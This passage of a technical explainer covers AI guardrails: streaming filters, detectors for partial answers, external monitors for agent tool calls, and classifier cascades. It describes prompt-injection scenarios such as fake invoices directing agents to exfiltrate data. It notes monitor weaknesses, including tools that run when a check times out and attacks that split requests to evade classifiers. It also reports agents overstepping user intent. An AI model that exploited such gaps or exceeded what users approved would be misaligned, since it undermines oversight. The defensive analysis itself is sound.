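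Developers building agents on Bedrock can set the chunk size, which is the number of characters between guardrail checks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters, or around eight words. Larger chunks mean fewer calls to the guardrail.

Azure also buffers by default, so its customers see text arrive in chunks instead of word by word. Its Asynchronous Filter sends each token immediately and stops the stream if it finds a violation. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. It recommends buffering for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the Asynchronous Filter for uses such as internal programming tools. In an October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the Asynchronous Filter was a preview for approved customers. It is now open to all customers.

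OpenAI's Guardrails library has no setting for chunks. By default, it holds the whole answer until every check has finished. If the developer turns on streaming, the checks on the prompt still run first, but the output checks run while the user reads, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content "may briefly appear". A gateway from the security company F5 collects the full answer from the main OpenAI, Google and Anthropic endpoints and delivers it in one piece, even if the application requests a stream.

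Developers have an obvious reason to prefer the faster modes. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, covers the complaint that Azure's text arrives slowly and "in big chunks". The first solution it lists, which came from users, is to switch the filter from the default mode to asynchronous. This fixes the problem, but it removes the guarantee that the filter has checked the text before the user sees it.

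### How much harmful text gets out

With immediate release, the number of harmful tokens shown is

*H* = *n* + *r* × *d*

where *n* is the number of harmful tokens that must appear before the detector can judge, *r* is the output rate in tokens per second, and *d* is the verdict delay, the time from that moment until the text stops. *H* can't exceed the total number of harmful tokens. This is the earlier formula for the hypothetical answer in another form, because the stop takes effect *n*/*r* + *d* seconds after the harm begins.

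If a model generates 80 tokens a second and a detector needs 20 harmful tokens and half a second, 20 + 80 × 0.5 = 60 tokens get out. If the detector runs on a remote service, the delay *d* also includes the round trip to that service.

Detectors that work in chunks have a larger *n* because they must wait for each chunk to fill. The table below assumes about four characters per token, so the 800-token answer is 3,200 characters long and turns harmful after character 800. The detector judges all the text so far at the end of each chunk and needs at least 20 harmful tokens to recognize the harm.

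| Chunk size | Buffered: wait for first text, plus the check | Buffered: harmful tokens shown | Immediate, 0.1 s delay | Immediate, 0.5 s delay | Immediate, 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 0.16 s | 12 | 33 | 65 | 185 |
| 200 characters | 0.63 s | 0 | 58 | 90 | 210 |
| 800 characters | 2.5 s | 0 | 208 | 240 | 360 |
| Whole answer | 10 s | 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

Larger chunks reduce exposure when the gateway buffers and increase it when the gateway doesn't. In the first row, the first harmful chunk contains only about 12 harmful tokens, so the detector lets it pass. By the end of the next chunk there are 25, and the gateway blocks that chunk. With immediate release, those 25 are already on the screen, and a half-second delay adds another 40.

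Azure's window of 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens. In the worst case, the filter would use the whole window, and 250 of the 600 harmful tokens, or nearly 190 words, would reach the user. The filter may often be quicker.

In buffered release, the verdict delay doesn't affect exposure, because no text is released until the verdict arrives. The number of harmful tokens shown is always less than *n*, but some can still get out if the harm starts near the end of a chunk. The table shows zeros partly because the harm in the second and third rows starts exactly at the start of a chunk. If it were equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk, a 50-token chunk would let some harmful text through in 19 of 50 cases, and a 200-token chunk in 19 of 200.

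The smaller the chunks, the faster each check must be. With 50-character chunks, the hypothetical answer requires 64 checks. If each takes half a second and the gateway runs them one after another, checking takes 32 seconds, though the model writes the answer in 10. With 200-character chunks, the answer requires only 16 checks, and each one finishes before the next chunk is ready.

### Masking and retracting

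AWS doesn't support masking in Bedrock's asynchronous mode because most secrets are too short to catch before the gateway sends them. At 80 tokens a second, a model outputs a card number in less than a tenth of a second. A detector can't recognize the number from its first four digits, and by the time it has processed all sixteen, the gateway has already sent them. Blocking later chunks doesn't help because the full number has already been disclosed.

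Masking therefore requires a buffer at least as long as the text to be masked. The gateway also has to keep the end of each chunk until it has seen the start of the next, because the text may be split between them. For example, a card number with spaces is 19 characters long and would cross the border between two 50-character chunks about 36% of the time.

Holding back a passage is easier if something marks it in advance. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* describes a filter, built for the Drupal website software, that looks for a start marker and a stop marker in the answer. It sends the text before the start marker immediately, holds back everything between the markers, and replaces it with a safe message. This works for a model's reasoning notes, which an application can have the model label, but not for harmful text that arrives unlabeled, such as a recipe for a poison.

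Azure offers a partial substitute by letting the application remove text after it has been shown. The Asynchronous Filter sends notes alongside the text, showing how far it has checked and which range each result covers. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications use these notes, for example to redact text already on the screen. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a user asks an older model, GPT-3.5, for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the stop signal covers characters 65 to 1,056. The notes refer only to text already sent, so the application would have to remove nearly 1,000 characters.

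Retraction can work on ordinary readers because text appears faster than they read it. At 80 tokens a second, text appears at about 3,600 words a minute, some fifteen times faster than most people read. In the hypothetical answer, the harmful part starts around word 150, which a careful reader would reach after more than half a minute. If the application removed it within three seconds, most people would never see it. Removing it also keeps it out of saved conversations and the context for the model's next answer.

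Retracting text after it has been sent doesn't work against anyone who wants to keep it. Someone who calls the API directly can have their program save every token and ignore the request to delete. A screen recording also preserves the text. If software acts on the text as it arrives, deleting the words doesn't undo the action. Retraction can spare someone an insult or graphic description they didn't want to see, but an operator shouldn't count on it against people looking for harmful instructions.

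### Judging an unfinished answer

The other way to reduce exposure is to lower *n* by training detectors on incomplete text. *From Judgment to Interference* found that detectors need this training. It trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to classify complete answers, then had it judge all the text so far after each new token. The model caught 98% of the harmful answers but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones. Checking after every token gives a detector trained on complete text so many chances to be wrong that it will often flag a harmless unfinished sentence.

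The team trained its alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, on 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers with labels on individual words. A language model first marked the harmful sentences. The team then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. The monitor learned to classify both single tokens and the whole answer, with a penalty for inconsistent results, such as classifying an answer as harmful but none of its tokens.

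On the held-out tenth of the data, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. It stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their length, and over 80% within the first 30%. The average stop came 18% of the way through, or after roughly 75 words, since harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words. The model would probably do worse on other traffic, because the test answers came from the same sources as the training answers and were labeled the same way.

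When the team did this work in 2025, it knew of no publicly available detector built for unfinished text and had to train its own baselines. Alibaba has since released Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of such detectors trained to find the first point at which an answer has become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) goes further with StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the answer is likely to become. The paper's example is an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". Nothing in it is dangerous yet, so a detector that looks for the first harmful point may let it pass, while StreamGuard should give it a high score.

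To produce training data, Kavumba and colleagues cut answers off at many points and had four language models write four continuations each. An existing safety classifier scored all 16 completed answers between 0 and 1, and the average became the target for that point:

*v* = (1/16) × (score of continuation 1 + … + score of continuation 16)

If 12 of 16 continuations scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target even if the original answer became harmful, because most continuations of "The" are harmless. The method also avoids the expense of labeling individual words, which would tie the data to one model's way of splitting text into tokens.

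The main timing test used 813 harmful answers, each annotated with the sentence where the harm begins. Kavumba and colleagues counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard was on time for 92.6%, late for 2.5% and missed 4.9%. For the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. On a set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, the false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

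This is a modest improvement, and the test is easier than it sounds. In 91% of the answers, the harm begins in the first sentence, so the result provides little evidence about answers that turn harmful late, like the hypothetical one. If text is released immediately, a stop counted as "on time" can also come after the user has seen the whole harmful sentence. On six broader collections of answers, StreamGuard's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 81.9 out of 100, against 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete answers reached 83.6, so judging unfinished text reduces accuracy only slightly, but none of these detectors is close to perfect. The Streaming Content Monitor's higher scores come from different data, so they don't show that it outperforms StreamGuard.

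The detectors that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. At 80 tokens a second, even the slowest would add less than one token to the exposure if it ran close to the gateway. Forecasting can also make *n* negative. If StreamGuard flagged the hypothetical answer 40 tokens before the harm began, a half-second verdict delay would let through only those 40 tokens, and the user would see nothing harmful even if the gateway released each token immediately.

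### Stopping early and stopping wrongly

A detector that acts on less text raises more false alarms. Requiring more harmful tokens before the Streaming Content Monitor ends an answer raised the share of flagged answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from 99% to 91%. Its developers suggest a low threshold for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where wrongly cutting off an answer does more damage than letting through an occasional bad sentence.

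Kavumba and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they changed how StreamGuard's training combines the 16 scores. Using the highest score treats a point in the answer as being as dangerous as its worst continuation, and using the lowest treats it as being as safe as its best one:

| Score used as target | Harmful answers stopped on time | Harmful answers missed | Harmless lookalikes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
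| Highest | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Using the highest score instead of the average stops another 25 of every 1,000 harmful answers on time, and wrongly stops another 23 of every 1,000 harmless lookalikes. But harmless answers are far more common. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million answers, the change would stop 25 more harmful ones on time and about 23,000 more harmless ones by mistake. The real number of wrongful stops should be much lower, because ordinary harmless answers are easier to recognize than the lookalikes in the test. The Iris probe, for instance, raised about a tenth as many false alarms on ordinary coding sessions as on deliberately difficult ones. Even a tenth of 23,000 would mean about 90 wrongful stops for each additional harmful answer stopped on time.

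StreamGuard learns what other models would probably write next, but the model it monitors may write something else, and changing the threshold doesn't fix this. After "To build a bomb, first you must", a well-behaved model might explain which licenses a demolition company needs. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a small Qwen model to write the continuations, the share of timely stops fell from 92.6% to 85.9%.

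How early a gateway should act therefore depends on which action it takes. Ending the answer on a weak suspicion is hard to justify, but the gateway could start buffering text instead of releasing it immediately. If the score rose at token 180 of the hypothetical answer, the gateway could hold the next 60 tokens while the model kept writing. By token 240 it would have 40 harmful tokens to judge and could discard the held text. If the alarm were false, the user would notice a pause of about three quarters of a second, plus the time taken by the check.

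## Asking a separate monitoring service for a verdict

A gateway or an agent can also leave the judgment to a separate monitoring service. For each check, the serving side pauses the request, gathers the data the service needs and sends it over the network. The service runs its detector and returns a verdict. Because the traffic doesn't pass through the service, the serving side has to carry out the verdict, for example by dropping an answer or skipping a tool call.

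LiteLLM's *HiddenLayer Guardrails* describes how LiteLLM, a gateway, can send every prompt and answer to a detection service from HiddenLayer, the company with the sidecar patent. If the verdict is to block, LiteLLM returns an error to the application. If it is "Redact", LiteLLM rewrites the offending text and continues. A company can also run HiddenLayer's service on its own machines, so a separate service doesn't have to be run by an outsider.

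A customer should test the agent and the monitoring service together, because blocking depends on both. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* provides a test phrase that always produces a block verdict. When the customer types it into an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the agent should show an error message. If the agent answers normally, either the verdict isn't arriving or the agent isn't acting on it.

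### Copilot Studio's check before each tool call

In September 2025, Microsoft released a public preview of a feature that connects the agents companies build in Copilot Studio to an outside monitoring service. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another security company's product or a system the customer built. The agent contacts the service every time it is about to use a tool.

Microsoft's guide for developers includes an example. A user asks an agent to email a customer, and the agent asks which one. The user names John Doe. The agent looks up his address and prepares the email, but the email also has a blind copy (BCC) to a hacker. Before sending it, the agent sends the monitoring service a request with four parts:

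| Part of the request | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planner context | The user's message, recent chat, earlier tool outputs and the agent's reason for choosing the tool | The request to email the customer, and the address the lookup returned |
| Tool definition | The tool's name, description and possible inputs | "Send email", with fields for the recipient and the blind copy |
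| Input values | The exact values the agent plans to use | The customer's address and the hacker's |
| Conversation metadata | Identifiers for the agent, the user, their organization and the conversation | Placeholder identifiers |

The context makes the check much easier. The recipient's address matches the result of the lookup, while the hacker's address appears nowhere in the conversation. With only the input values, the service would see two addresses and have little reason to suspect either one. (In Microsoft's example the hacker's address contains the word "hacker", but real attackers are rarely so helpful.)

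The reply has one required field, "blockAction", which is true or false. The service can add a numeric code, a readable reason and technical details. In the example, it returns "true" and gives the blind copy's noncompliant address as the reason. The format has no field for corrected inputs, so the service can't tell the agent to send the message without the blind copy. After a block, the agent stops working and notifies the user.

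The service has one second to reply, and by default the agent uses the tool if no reply arrives in time. Microsoft runs the check only for agents that use "generative orchestration", in which a language model plans the steps, and not for "classic" agents.

In January 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published three attack scenarios for this check. In one, a finance agent automatically processes every message sent to a company's invoice mailbox. It can create payment records, send confirmations and search a finance policy file. An attacker sends a message that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge base for unrelated sensitive information and email the results to the attacker. The agent adds both steps to its plan.

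Before the search runs, Copilot Studio sends Defender the search query, the outputs of earlier steps and the context of the incoming email. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never reads the sensitive information. If Defender had missed the search, trying to email the results would have triggered another check. But the same detector would be using much of the same evidence, so an attack that got past the first check would probably have a good chance of passing the second. Microsoft based these illustrative scenarios on observed and emerging attack techniques, but they don't show how often Defender catches such attacks.

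A block also creates an alert for the security team in Defender's portal. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, these alerts appear only if there is a separate connection to Microsoft 365. Defender still blocks suspicious tool calls without it.

### Judging an action instead of a text

A detector for harmful text mostly looks at what the words mean, but a detector for tool calls has to judge what the call would do. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of "rm -rf /", a command that tells a computer to delete all its files. The command could be harmless in a Linux lesson but disastrous in a tool call. The verdict of Llama Guard, a widely used text detector, depends on the words around the command and not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible.

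The detector also needs to know what the user asked for. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a check in which a language model compares each planned tool call with the user's request and the company's written rules. In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The check allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document that contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The agent has permission to delete drafts, but the user didn't ask it to, so the check denies the call.

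A short wait is also easier to accept before a tool call. A chat user starts reading at the first token, so adding 300 milliseconds to a 500-millisecond wait makes the service feel slower. Someone who asks an agent to reconcile a month of invoices is waiting for the finished job. A script as long as the hypothetical answer takes the model 10 seconds to write, so a 300-millisecond check adds only 3% to that time.

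Checks can slow an agent substantially. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a guard model that decides whether to execute a tool call, refuse it or ask a person. In a test with 277 steps, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step and the guard added 1.57 seconds, or 42%. Llama Guard added only 0.15 seconds, but it returned just "safe" or "unsafe".

Waiting for a check can prevent most attacks without making the agent much less useful. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small guard model that checks each tool call before it runs. On two sets of simulated attacks, the guard model reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, while the agent's average score on its legitimate tasks fell by 2.8 points.

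A false alarm may also do little harm. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that a refused action wastes one step, because the agent can try another way, while a wrong action can corrupt the data the agent is working on. The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the refusal. Google's check replaces the tool call with a denial message, and the agent can explain the problem to the user. In Copilot Studio the agent stops, so a false alarm at the ninth step of a ten-step task could make the user lose the whole task.

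### Where the delay comes from

The delay of a remote check is the sum of three parts:

delay = network time + queueing time + classification time

Network time is the round trip between the serving side and the monitoring service. Queueing time is the wait for a free processor at the service, and classification time is how long the detector takes to produce a verdict.

Queueing time can change quickly as traffic rises. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average wait is

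classification time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the fraction of the time that the processor is busy. If classification takes 50 milliseconds, the average wait is 50 milliseconds when the processor is busy half the time, but 450 milliseconds when it is busy 90% of the time. A service therefore needs spare capacity to give fast verdicts.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector that Uber runs on the inputs and outputs of its customer-facing agents. The detector is a language model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them used per token. It outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", to keep classification fast. About 93% of the text it receives is the same instructions and policy material each time, so the server processes that text once, then stores and reuses the result.

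On one AI chip, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second. The 99th percentile, the time that only one call in 100 exceeds, rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds. These figures exclude network time. Uber had also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic through their APIs, but network and serving overhead kept them from reliably finishing in under 100 milliseconds.

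There are published latencies for three other systems. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) timed a small classifier on a single GPU. Alice, which sells a detection service, timed requests to its public endpoint. *Gate AI* (2026) combined timings from the product's own hardware to estimate the delay for a two-stage detector, where about 10% of requests need the second stage.

| Source | What the time covers | Typical | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
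|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | One model call, without the network | 19–25 ms (median) | – | 77–104 ms |
| *Reflex-Guard* | The whole pipeline on one GPU | 41 ms (median) | – | 326 ms |
| Alice | A request to the public endpoint, including the network | 69 ms (mean) | 119 ms | – |
| *Gate AI* | Both stages, without cold starts or bursts of traffic | – | 571 ms | 612 ms |

The hardware and inputs differ too much for a ranking, but the table shows that a typical latency can be misleading. In *Reflex-Guard*, the 99th percentile is about eight times the median, although the test used only 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two. An agent encounters slow checks more often than a chat user does because it needs more checks. If a task requires 20 tool calls, each checked once, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one check falls in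 the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

If the gateway releases the hypothetical answer immediately and the service needs 20 harmful tokens to recognize the harm, about 26 harmful tokens get out with Alice's average delay and about 69 with Gate AI's 99th-percentile delay.

All the delays in the table are below Copilot Studio's one-second limit. The *SAFETY SENTRY* guard, which averages 1.57 seconds, would usually be too slow. This is partly because it writes about 78 tokens per verdict, including an explanation, while Llama Guard writes three. *Protect* (2025) describes a detector that sends the verdict first, so the gateway can act on it, and then sends the explanation for the logs. Copilot Studio doesn't require an explanation, so a service could return only the verdict in time and write the explanation to its own logs afterwards.

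### Running the check before the model or alongside it

Suppose a check on a prompt takes 300 milliseconds and the model needs 500 milliseconds to produce its first token. The user then waits

300 + 500 = 800 milliseconds in series, or

max(300, 500) = 500 milliseconds in parallel.

The parallel check adds no delay because the verdict arrives 200 milliseconds before the first token. If the check takes 612 milliseconds instead, the user waits 612 milliseconds when it runs in parallel and 1,112 when it runs in series. This assumes that the gateway holds the answer until the verdict arrives, as LiteLLM does in its parallel mode.

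That mode checks only the prompt, so it would miss the hypothetical answer if the prompt looked innocent. LiteLLM can also check the finished answer, but then the user has to wait for the whole answer.

Running the check in parallel wastes the work the model does on prompts that the service then blocks. If the service blocks 1% of prompts and they are about as long as the others, the waste is at most about 1% of the model's work. Most chatbot operators would probably accept that to spare the other 99% of users a 300-millisecond wait. The tradeoff gets worse if someone floods the service with forbidden prompts, because each one takes up time on the AI chips before the verdict arrives.

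OpenAI's software kit for building agents runs input checks in parallel with the model by default, so an agent can act before the verdict arrives. Suppose a message tricks an agent into deleting a folder. The model produces the tool call after 600 milliseconds, and the deletion runs immediately. If the monitoring service is busy and takes 700 milliseconds to return its verdict, the files will already have been deleted.

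A developer can avoid this by letting the model plan while the check runs but holding every tool call until the verdict arrives.

A check on a tool call has much less to overlap with, because the service can't start until the model has written the call's inputs. Ten 300-millisecond checks add three seconds to the task. The agent could run a call that only reads data while it waits for the verdict, and discard the results if the service blocks the call. But even a web search can do harm if the search text contains a customer's password.

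### The case for a shared service

A monitoring service that works on text and planned actions can apply the same policy to many models, whereas an activation probe fits only one. Google Cloud's policy engine, which makes the decisions in Google's tool-call check, reads the formats of Gemini, Claude, Mistral and any server that follows OpenAI's format. One engine can cover agents in many projects, and Google's Agent Gateway enforces the verdicts. Copilot Studio's administrators can also connect many agents to one monitoring service without writing code.

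However, coverage depends on how the service is connected. Google's customers have to list the request path of each model API their agents use, so an agent that uses an unlisted path would presumably go unchecked. The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, according to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, so the agent has to receive the model's output without streaming.

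A single policy written to cover every agent may be too vague to work well for any of them. Pal and colleagues tested this with simulated agents for banking, travel and office work. A language model given only a general description of each agent caught 92.6% of attacks but 57.3% of requests outside the agent's purpose, such as asking a banking agent to book a hotel. When the model was given a list of permitted requests for each agent, it caught 83.3% of out-of-purpose requests, and 93.5% after the team studied the errors and revised the lists. False alarms stayed below 4% throughout. Uber therefore shares one detector among its agents but gives each agent its own policy.

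A separate service can also run a larger detector than a gateway could. In Uber's tests, a model with 3 billion parameters approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set, while the 30-billion-parameter model approved at least 99%. But the larger model was no better at stopping attacks, letting through 15% of a set of general attacks compared with 11% for the smaller one. Another 30-billion-parameter model let through only 7%, but Uber rejected it because its median latency was 150 milliseconds.

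Training can make up for a monitoring model's small size. StepGuard, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 84.8% accuracy on two tests of individual tool calls, compared with 81.3% for OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4. A company could run a model that small close to its agents and avoid much of the network delay.

Some checks don't need a language model. *Look Before You Leap* recommends simple fixed rules for actions that software can verify, such as confirming that a file exists before the agent writes to it. In Microsoft's email example, a rule forbidding blind copies to outside addresses would have worked, with no network call and the same result every time. Google warns that its language model's verdicts may vary and recommends a trial run before enforcement. But a fixed rule can't easily judge whether a user wanted the agent to delete some drafts. An operator can use rules for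 the clear cases and send only suspicious ones to the service, which saves a lot of time when the service is much slower. In *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a local filter took about 0.06 milliseconds, while the cloud stage, which also had to generate a plan, took about 288 milliseconds.

A shared service can also learn from many customers. If an attacker sends the same fake invoice to 200 companies, each company sees only one odd email, but the service can recognize the first copy and block the rest. This requires pooling customers' data, which some customers may not accept. Uber similarly applies a central list of known attacks to all its own agents.

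When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to the detector's lists of permitted ones, it caught 99.2% of attacks instead of 97.0%, but it also blocked 8.2% of legitimate requests instead of 3.6%. That is a poor trade for most agents because legitimate requests usually far outnumber attacks. A bad entry in a central list would also cause false alarms in every agent at once.

Finally, the operator of a separate service can update it without changing the model server. Uber distributes policy changes as configuration files. A new policy first runs in "shadow mode", where it evaluates real traffic but can't block anything, and staff compare its verdicts with those of the current policy. It then blocks requests in a limited rollout before it fully replaces the current policy. If it performs badly, Uber keeps or restores the old one.

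Customers of an outside service have less control over updates. On July 1, 2026, Microsoft moved the blocking rules for Agent 365, its system for managing companies' agents, to a new settings page. Existing rules stopped blocking that day, and customers had to redefine them. The change didn't affect Copilot Studio's rules, and Microsoft published instructions for the switch. But a customer that missed the notice could have lost the protection without changing anything in its own systems.

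## Screening locally and escalating to a stronger monitor

An operator can run a cheap detector on all traffic and send only what it flags to a slower or more expensive monitor. This is called a cascade. For example, a small classifier might clear 95 of every 100 prompts within a few milliseconds. The other five, which might include a chemistry student's homework and a request for a nerve agent, go to a large language model that can tell the two apart.

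The operator can run the second stage in the same data center as the main model or use another company's service. In the design that *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines, every stage runs on local hardware, including the language model that reviews some of the unclear cases. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described cascades for their own traffic. The second stages are the companies' own models, so escalated cases stay within each company.

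Some cascades block nothing until the second stage agrees. In others, the first stage decides the clear cases, both harmful and harmless, and escalates only the uncertain ones. *StepShield* (2026) describes a monitor for agents in which fixed rules give each step a confidence score between 0 and 1, and only steps that score between 0.40 and 0.80 go to a language model.

### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking one item is

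average cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

*StepShield* screens steps with rules that cost practically nothing and escalates 25.8% of steps to a language model, which costs $0.0003 per step. Checking a million steps therefore costs about $77, compared with $300 if the language model checked every step.

A cascade can also cost more than sending everything to the stronger model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) calculates the break-even point for systems that try a cheap model before an expensive one. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, it has to handle at least a third of the traffic without escalating it to break even.

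Better accuracy often requires more escalation. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) paired a detector of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. The pair's score on test prompts rose from 77.4 to 81.1, but only when the share of prompts sent to the large detector rose from 43% to 62%. The amount of escalation depends heavily on which scores count as uncertain. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a detector with a threshold of 0.15. Escalating scores within 0.05 of the threshold covers only borderline cases, from 0.10 to 0.20. Escalating scores within 0.15 covers everything from 0 to 0.30, and the second stage then accounts for most of the running time.

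The same formula gives the average delay, but that average can hide how long escalated commands take. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a cascade on 10,007 commands that agents proposed. The classifier alone took 4 milliseconds and wrongly flagged 16.35% of the harmless commands. When a small language model reviewed the 42.9% of commands that the classifier rated critical, false alarms fell to 1.73% and the average time rose to 520 milliseconds. This implies that each review took (520 − 4) / 0.429, or about 1,200 milliseconds. The cascade's average is well under Copilot Studio's one-second limit, but a typical escalated command would exceed it. By default, the agent would then run that command even though the classifier had rated it critical.

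### What a cascade misses

When both stages must agree before a block,

total detection = first-stage detection × second-stage detection among escalated cases

Suppose the first stage catches 95% of harmful answers and the second catches 90% of those it receives. Out of 1,000 harmful answers, the first stage escalates 950 and the second blocks 855, so total detection is 85.5%. The second stage wrongly clears 95 answers and never receives the other 50, so even a perfect second stage would block only 950.

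False alarm rates multiply in the same way, which is the design's main advantage. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless answers and the second confirms 2% of those flags, the system blocks only 0.1% of harmless answers. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for the first stage, so that it misses very few harmful answers.

If the first stage can block the clearest cases by itself, fewer harmful answers reach users. Suppose it blocks 600 of the 950 outright and escalates the other 350, of which the second stage catches 90%. The total caught rises to 915. The 50 harmful answers that the first stage cleared still reach users, and the second stage no longer reviews harmless answers that the first stage wrongly blocks as clear cases.

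The second number in the formula is the detection rate among escalated cases, which can differ from the detector's usual rate. A detector that catches 90% of all harmful answers by itself could give the example cascade a total detection rate anywhere from 85% to 90%. The total reaches 90% if the detector would also have missed the 50 harmful answers that the first stage missed. Shared mistakes on harmless answers make the cascade worse, because the second stage confirms the first stage's false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) concludes that two prompts to the same model amount to one detector with extra delay.

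Anthropic's experience suggests that this is too pessimistic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company uses one model, Sonnet 4.6, to check its coding agent's actions in up to two stages. The model first answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it gets the same material again and reasons before it decides.

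| Test set | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: caught | 93.4% | 83% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: caught | 98.2% | 94.3% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms, even though it used the same model as the first. It also let through about 11% of the real overstepping actions that the first look had caught, but that figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had approved it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

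A person isn't necessarily a better second stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions, one of which was clearly dangerous. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. If the first stage flagged 95% of dangerous actions and equally inattentive people reviewed them, the cascade would catch about 13%. But a good first stage might make reviewers more attentive by sending them far fewer cases. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

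### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built a cascade to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its previous system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could get past that system by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt.

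The team therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with its prompt while the model is still writing. To compare the systems, Anthropic paid testers to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, about half the rate. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute.

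Extra context can make a monitor less reliable. In auto mode, Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the tools' outputs before the classifier judges an action. Including them made the classifier worse at catching overstepping, and a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous.

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first put a smaller language model in front of the exchange classifier. The small model used about a third as much compute as the classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic to it, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. The small model accounted for 77% of that, so it was the obvious part to replace. In the final system, a linear probe on the main model's activations screens everything with almost no extra compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The average falls to about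 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving the paper reports.

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Part of that reduction comes from updating the second-stage classifier, which alone cut compute by a factor of three, rather than from the cascade. The final system uses about 29 times less compute than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.

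The second stage is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the task. It doesn't simply overrule the probe, because the final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Higher scores mean more suspicion. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3, so a high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. Combining them worked well in tests on recorded attacks, probably because the probe and the classifier gave less similar scores than two text classifiers did.

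Anthropic ran the final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05%. The paper's table gives 0.073% for its version of the older system and 0.036% for the cascade with the small language model, so the final system flagged about a third less than the older one and somewhat more than the cascade it replaced. Comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for the original system a year earlier overstates the reduction.

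Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. They would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts at the earlier cascade's rate, and about 3.7 at the older system's rate. This is a good result, but one discovery is too few to compare the systems precisely. Experts outside the bounty program did find universal attacks on the earlier cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools.

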